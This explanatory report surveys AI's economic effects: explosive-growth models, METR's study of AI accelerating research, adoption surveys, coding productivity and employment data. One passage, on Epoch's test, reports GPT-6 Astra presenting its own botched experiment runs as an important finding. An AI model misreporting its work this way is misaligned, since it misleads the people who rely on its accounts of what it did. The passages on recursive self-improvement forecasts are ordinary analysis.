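Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Now let effort depend on technology. A 1 percent rise in *A* increases research effort by *T* percent because better AI does more of the research, and by another *E* percent because a richer economy spends more on it. The growth rate of *A* then keeps rising as *A* rises if

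λ × (*T* + *E*) > β.

In an example with invented numbers, λ is 1 and β is 1.5, so each doubling of technology makes further progress almost three times as hard. If AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as good does twice as much of it, *T* is 1, which is too small to cause an explosion alone. An *E* of 0.6 is also too small alone, but their sum of 1.6 is enough. In Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, which they fit to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years.

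Jones and Tonetti's condition has the same form, but their model includes only the economic loop, with λ at 1 and β at 3. The loop's strength is about 2.85 in the slow case, which is about 5 percent short of explosive growth, and 6.2 in the fast case. The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it is a poor guide to when. In the January version, the slow case met the condition, yet output in 2060 was only 19 percent higher than with steady growth.

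*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the number of researchers has been growing. If software improves faster than research effort grows, λ is larger than β, and the software loop can cause an explosion without help from the wider economy. Forethought found that this is likely the case. AI that could do all of the work of AI development might then improve dramatically within months, even with no new chips.

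Developers' computing power grew along with their staff, so some of the progress in this comparison may have come from running more and larger experiments. If so, extra researchers without extra chips would achieve less than Forethought's ratio implies. For example, if half the cost of AI research is researchers' time and half is computing for experiments, then at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double the pace of research. Forethought considers this obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and thinks developers could find ways around both. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But software alone cannot end a shortage of chips, because factories have to be built to make them.

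### How far the past is a guide

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is a reply to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Coey's general objection is that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all of its parts. Readers can check several of the more specific objections against the equations.

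Coey questions how the model treats the difficulty of research. Jones and Tonetti fix λ and β at values from earlier studies, but AI may help scientists find and combine past work, which would lower β. In the slow case, lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would be enough to produce explosive growth. Growth that only just crosses the threshold would still take many decades to look explosive, so Coey's point matters only if AI changes these values by a lot. Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas as one kind and so cannot represent AI that improves itself, which Davidson and colleagues' model can.

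Coey also argues that inventors will target the bottlenecks. Once contract reviews are free, for example, the profit is in automating client meetings. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out, because it assumes new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But the same incentive has existed for decades. Anyone who could have automated nursing or teaching since 1950 would have become very rich, yet the overall rate of automation stayed near 2 percent a year and has slowed slightly since 2000. The historical data therefore already includes whatever inventors achieved by targeting bottlenecks.

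Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms can accumulate through investment and set to work alongside people. Coey's equation treats them exactly as it treats machines, so adding them matters only if they are good at tasks that earlier machines could not do, or if firms can multiply them much faster. Coey's last objection, which may matter more, is that Jones and Tonetti have either a person or a machine do each task, whereas people often work with AI. If AI helped an electrician finish jobs 3 percent faster every year, growth could not sink to 0.5 percent even if machines never replaced electricians. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and has not built these changes into one.

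The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the elasticity is the wrong number to argue about, because it limits growth only while people do the scarce tasks, and general-purpose robots could take those over by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

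The argument is that AI changed about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. That is a fair criticism of using past automation to forecast future automation. The argument has weaker support when it moves from software to robots. Bayesian Investor points to the growing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, claims that the trend extends to physical work, and cites two research projects on robot dexterity. Robots also have to be manufactured, and the blog describes the remaining hardware problems as ordinary engineering. Jones uses self-driving cars to warn that such engineering can be slow. They did well in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and are still spreading more than twenty years later.

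Even Bayesian Investor expects weak links after 2030, probably in energy. Robots could help end a power shortage by building power stations, whereas a shortage of electricians lasts until more people are trained. Growth could be far above 2 percent and still well short of explosive.

Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every link must improve before output rises much. But they may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system without any advances in robotics.

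### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an eleven-week study of whether AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests until October 2025, and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

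METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the public version of the study omits its evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, which would mean AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.

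This is the first detailed evidence from inside a leading developer that the software loop is running, and it counts against the view that experiments already hold AI research back. But it covers only one company for one year, and the index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, where AI improves fastest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic told investors in a filing only that it might cross that threshold imminently. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

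The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its dates within a week. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts than before. Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. By November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They calculated that the speed-up METR attributes to AI is five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. They warned that they had written the update quickly and that the modelling might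 contain errors. The change rests mainly on METR's estimate, including the 80 percent guess, so it could reverse if that estimate is wrong.

Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though the same round-up includes many sceptics.

All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. A superhuman AI researcher would bring the software feedback loop to full strength, but that alone would not make the economy grow at 30 percent a year. Growth that fast would also depend on how soon the resulting AI could do the remaining work, including physical work, and how fast people could build the chips, robots and power stations it needed.

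Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's article on broad automation, takes explosive growth seriously, and Jones and Tonetti cite a 2023 paper Erdil co-wrote as one of several that highlight the possibility. But the article argues that most of AI's value comes from doing ordinary work across the economy. If so, most of the gain would still be to come after a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the wait is far longer, and people continue to do essential work into the next century.

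## How quickly organisations adopt AI and rearrange work

A model that can review contracts adds nothing to national output until law offices use it and change how they work. The change comes in steps, and different people have to act at each one.

In a law office, AI adoption usually starts when one lawyer tries a chatbot on a few clauses, which takes an afternoon and needs nobody's approval. Before lawyers can use it on clients' files, the office has to agree terms with a supplier, decide which documents the model may access, and connect it to the system that stores them. Reviews then take minutes, but each one still waits two days for a partner to check it. Clients notice little until the office changes who checks what and stops charging by the hour. It can then offer new services, such as fixed-price reviews for small businesses that could never afford a lawyer. Finally, clients leave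 slower competitors, or those competitors copy what the office did.

Many workers started using AI before their employers did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while about 18 percent of American firms said they used AI. Part of the gap exists because large firms are more likely to adopt AI and employ more people. Some of the rest is probably due to people using chatbots without telling their employers.

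### What took decades with electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power stations in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so managers had to put machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors. The whole shaft turned even if only one department was working. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the factory ran.

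The larger gain came from putting a small motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into cheaper single-storey buildings. But the old steam equipment still worked, and scrapping it early was unprofitable. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn to design a different kind of factory. Fast-growing industries changed first because they were putting up new buildings anyway. In the 1920s, TFP in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David statistically links about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

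A law office that reviews contracts with AI but changes nothing else is like a factory that installs a new motor but keeps its old shafts. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias (GPT here means general-purpose technology), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI will take decades to have a big economic effect because firms will have to reorganise first, as they did with steam, electricity and personal computers.

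### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work

The main official figures come from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent said so, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the new wording raised the figure to about 18 percent.

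AI use had reached 24.6 percent by the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 percent the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Averaged over six surveys, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 percent of those with five to nine, as Willison shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Later figures may not be comparable, because on 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau started asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

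Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly accurately. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. Since then, adoption has slightly exceeded firms' expectations. Between December and early May, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI six months later, as the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports, and nearly 25 percent were using it by early October.

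The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American firm. Other counts are much higher because they cover different firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but it counted only customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The consulting firm McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten organisations were using AI. More than a third of its respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026*.

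These numbers don't measure how much work AI does. A shop that had a chatbot write one advertisement in the past fortnight counts as a user in the Census survey, just like a bank that runs its call centre on AI. In the Census study *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The study's employment-weighted adoption rate of 32 percent is the share of people whose employer uses AI somewhere, including people who don't use it themselves.

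*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

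In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI's share of American work grows more than eightfold by 2030 from the 1.4 percent they estimated for mid-2026. About a third of employees already worked at a firm with AI by the start of 2026, so if every other firm adopted it to the same extent, the amount of work done with AI would only triple. To reach the scenario's level, the average firm would also have to use AI for about three times as much of its work.

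### Faster programming and finished software

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI, so software development provides early evidence of how heavy use affects output. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers through the transition.

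The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company issued the order, but output rose by about 12 percent when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

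AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at once, some of which may also involve AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, which could bias the estimate. Two stricter methods give average gains of only 14 to 18 percent, and the larger of these could be due to chance. However, both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

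The gain was also larger in newer code, just as new technology had helped recently built factories most. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The extra code created a backlog for reviewers, because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company moved much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The company may have reorganised its work in the way that factories needed to, or it may have lowered its standards. Developers did not have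 to undo more changes than before, which favours the first explanation, but some software faults take years to show up.

He and colleagues counted code changes, which customers never see. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

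| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide when a program is ready, and these stages limit how much is released. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, half the value Korinek and colleagues use between tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code makes up half the cost of a release and becomes free. At an elasticity of 0.25, the same people doing the remaining work could produce only 26 percent more releases.

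Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, though by very different amounts across the marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where better programs could raise output without needing to be sold.

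### Work that is nearly good enough

Some of AI's output still needs so much correction that it saves little time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of six models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

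Checking AI work takes time because a manager who reads only the conclusions can miss errors. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test covers a few tasks at one research organisation, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as routine office work.

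An AI that scores 82 percent may take over less than 82 percent of the work, because someone still has to find the 18 percent it missed, and sometimes that takes as long as doing the job. Once a model gets a task right nearly every time, it can quickly start saving work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeds on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If models become that reliable at many tasks at about the same time, output could rise much faster than it has so far.

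### Licences and safety rules

A clinic needs the state's permission to let AI prescribe drugs, whereas a software company can use AI to review code whenever it likes. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

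Without the pilot, there would be no legal use to expand. A better model would not speed up the early stages, because their pace depends on the number of patients. Each expansion is based on real cases, which may persuade other states to allow the same use.

Regulators can also reverse course. On 11 November, California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

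Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries that driverless cars would have prevented. But an average over past miles does not show how the cars behave in rare situations, and a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet. Regulators therefore have reason to consider more than the average, and firms that depend on their approval cannot count on expanding steadily.

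### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI's effects to arrive sooner than those of steam or electricity because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Most offices already have the computers they need, whereas factories had to buy motors and wiring. Suppliers can also improve a model for all their customers on the same day, while a factory had to buy a new motor to get a better one.

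Hanson replies that adding economic value with AI takes far more than an internet connection and ordinary language, and that many firms have found it hard. AI agents weaken this reply because they can do part of the integration. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. Because it uses the programs a firm already has, the firm may not need programmers to connect them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and an agent that fails more than a quarter of the time still needs someone to watch it.

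Agents cannot decide who may see a client's file or who is liable when a record is wrong. Those decisions may take longer as agents become more capable, because a firm that lets an agent change its records has more to lose than one that lets a chatbot draft emails. The software company that He and colleagues studied had few such obstacles. It already favoured AI, set no limits on spending and had a clear target, yet it took ten months to double its pull requests. That is slow compared with the release of new models, but far faster than the decades factories took. He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound for what others should expect.

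AI may spread fastest through new firms, because they have no old routines to replace. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. A law firm organised around AI could open within months, because it would not need a new kind of building as electric factories did. It would still have to persuade clients to leave the lawyers they already trust.

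## What employment and wage data show so far

No official statistic counts the jobs that AI has removed, because a law office that decides not to hire a junior lawyer doesn't report that decision. Economists instead compare people whose work AI can do with people whose work it can't, and look for differences that appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How researchers look for AI's effect

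Most studies start by giving each occupation an exposure score. The US government lists the tasks that make up each occupation. In the most common method, GPT-4 rated how much of each task a language model could do, and researchers combined the ratings by occupation. Software developers and receptionists score high, and cleaners and construction workers score low. Researchers then sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and follow employment in each.

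*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known example. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 set to 100).

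That 19 percent measures the gap that has opened between two groups, so it overstates the jobs lost. A young person who gives up on programming to become an electrician widens the gap both by leaving the exposed group and by joining the other. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent.

In this comparison, anything else that hit exposed occupations harder also looks like an effect of AI, and at least three other things happened at about the same time. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Technology companies and other office employers had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work also made offshoring easier, because if an American already does a job from home, someone abroad can often do it for less pay.

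Exposure scores make these causes hard to separate. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, and many require a degree. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. Anything that hurts young graduates can therefore look like an effect of AI. The scores also describe what AI could do, not what employers use it for. Measures based on Claude conversations capture actual use, but only by one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies each conversation as automating the work or assisting with it.

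Other researchers compare firms or workers that adopted AI with those that did not. This can avoid relying on the scores, but early adopters may have been growing faster than the others before they adopted AI.

### Young workers in American payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Across all ages, they find no widespread job losses. Employment has grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

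The gap for 22- to 25-year-olds was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened to 19 percent, while experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap exists because employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have become less likely to quit or lose them since 2022.

Employment growth also varied with how occupations used AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, it was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's AI use leaned towards automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point after 40. AI use that assists workers was not linked to a similar reduction for young people, and it was linked to slightly faster employment growth for people over 40.

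Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing what textbooks and manuals contain, which is much of what a new graduate brings to a job, and worse at what people learn through practice. Occupations that rely on textbook knowledge had slower entry-level growth, but this relationship was not statistically significant after they controlled for education.

### Testing the other explanations

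Critics quickly proposed other causes. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), and others blamed overhiring in technology, remote work and pandemic distortions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI at firms with records since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
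|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure used comes from data before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms changes it little, so overhiring in technology is not enough to explain it.

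The pandemic explains an earlier part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points further, which a return to normal would not explain. Offshoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

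Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half, so education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The adjustment is correct if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces what colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as a range, roughly 9 to 18 points, and say that neither is causal. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

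The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference.

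### Other American studies, and Denmark

Government records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employees to employers. In the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired less. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

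Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing weakens the case that AI caused the drop, because even ten months later, fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI. AI could not yet have been doing much of the work, though employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of it.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026) used the government's monthly household survey in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study for the Dallas Fed. They found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that AI had raised overall unemployment slightly at most. Hisokawa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet* that a study by Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but about 14 percent less hiring of 22- to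 25-year-olds into them.

Studies of firms suggest that companies can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Fortune reported that the consulting firm PwC found headcount growing faster at companies with a lot of AI than at those least exposed to it, but the entry-level share of new staff appeared to be shrinking. PwC sells advice on AI, and successful companies may have more money to spend on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of résumés and job adverts by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found fewer people entering junior roles.

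The clearest evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared changes among AI adopters and non-adopters, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. The work itself had changed, with new tasks such as overseeing AI. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

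The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap kept growing during those months. Employers that use AI and those that don't would also show similar results if all employers in an occupation were hiring less because they expected AI to improve. But if AI had already replaced many people where employers used it most, the Danish comparison of workplaces should have shown it.

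### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has changed little compared with employment, and that starting pay for young workers is not clearly related to exposure to AI. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs. Tucker finds slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using Claude data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

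Both work for Apollo, an investment firm. The decline they found was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. This is odd because occupations exposed to AI pay better on average than others. A general slowdown in pay for low-wage service jobs could produce the same numbers. For now, the evidence that AI is holding down wages is weaker than the evidence that it is reducing junior hiring.

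### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

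The researchers say that the missing workers reflect reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. RAISE US's main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

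The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million gap depends on the trend chosen for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, put the gap at twice that size in early 2026. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that finance, information, and professional and business services added 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. Over three years, that difference adds up to a gap of about 2.4 million jobs.

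AI probably did not start the decline in white-collar employment, which peaked in April 2023, when very few firms used AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these sectors' output kept growing while their employment shrank, so weak demand is not an obvious cause either. AI would let companies produce more with fewer staff, but the same pattern would appear if companies had hired too many people and found they could manage without them.

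The payroll data suggest a rough upper limit for AI's share of the missing jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Suppose they are a tenth of the 32 million white-collar workers, that all of them have exposed jobs, and that AI caused the entire 21-percentage-point difference in job growth between exposed and other young workers. AI would then account for about 670,000 jobs, less than half of the 1.5 million, and adjusting for education would roughly halve that estimate. The rest of the missing jobs would have to be among older workers, for whom exposed occupations have done about as well as others. AI may account for several hundred thousand of the missing jobs, but the evidence does not support attributing most of them to it.

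### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

Suppose 15 of a law office's 100 staff leave each year, and the office normally replaces them all. If it hires only 10 people one year, its hiring falls by a third and its staff shrinks by 5 percent, without any layoffs. It needs layoffs only if it wants to shrink by more than 15 percent in a year. Hiring less also avoids severance pay, keeps people who know the clients, and is easy to reverse if the AI works less well than expected.

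When many offices do this, workers see fewer openings elsewhere and stay in their jobs. If only 12 people leave, the office has to cut hiring to 7 to shrink by the same amount. A small drop in the number of staff firms want can therefore cause a large drop in openings, which mostly hurts people looking for a first job. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

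These graduates also miss the experience they would need for senior work. Firms may therefore run short of experienced people in ten years, but no single firm has much reason to train juniors whom a competitor can hire away. Hiring rates can understate the damage. Tucker found that the rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, because the workforce had shrunk along with the number of hires.

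A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap without AI. People in exposed occupations often start work at 22 or later because they need a degree, so a hiring freeze affects more of them at the ages these studies examine. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. They also cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which may be an early sign of the next stage.

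### Three positions on what comes next

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the foreign-policy research institute Carnegie Endowment, sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The three groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how many new jobs it will create.

People alarmed about AI expect it to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. They cite results such as those on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks that take professionals about seven hours, where expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. They also doubt that new work will appear fast enough. For example, if one employee supervises four self-checkout machines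 that replaced four cashiers, productivity rises but three jobs disappear.

Some people expect AI to take several decades to reshape economies, because it still fails at long and complicated jobs, makes unpredictable mistakes, and requires firms to reorganise. In March 2026, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, matched human quality on only 4.17 percent of the projects.

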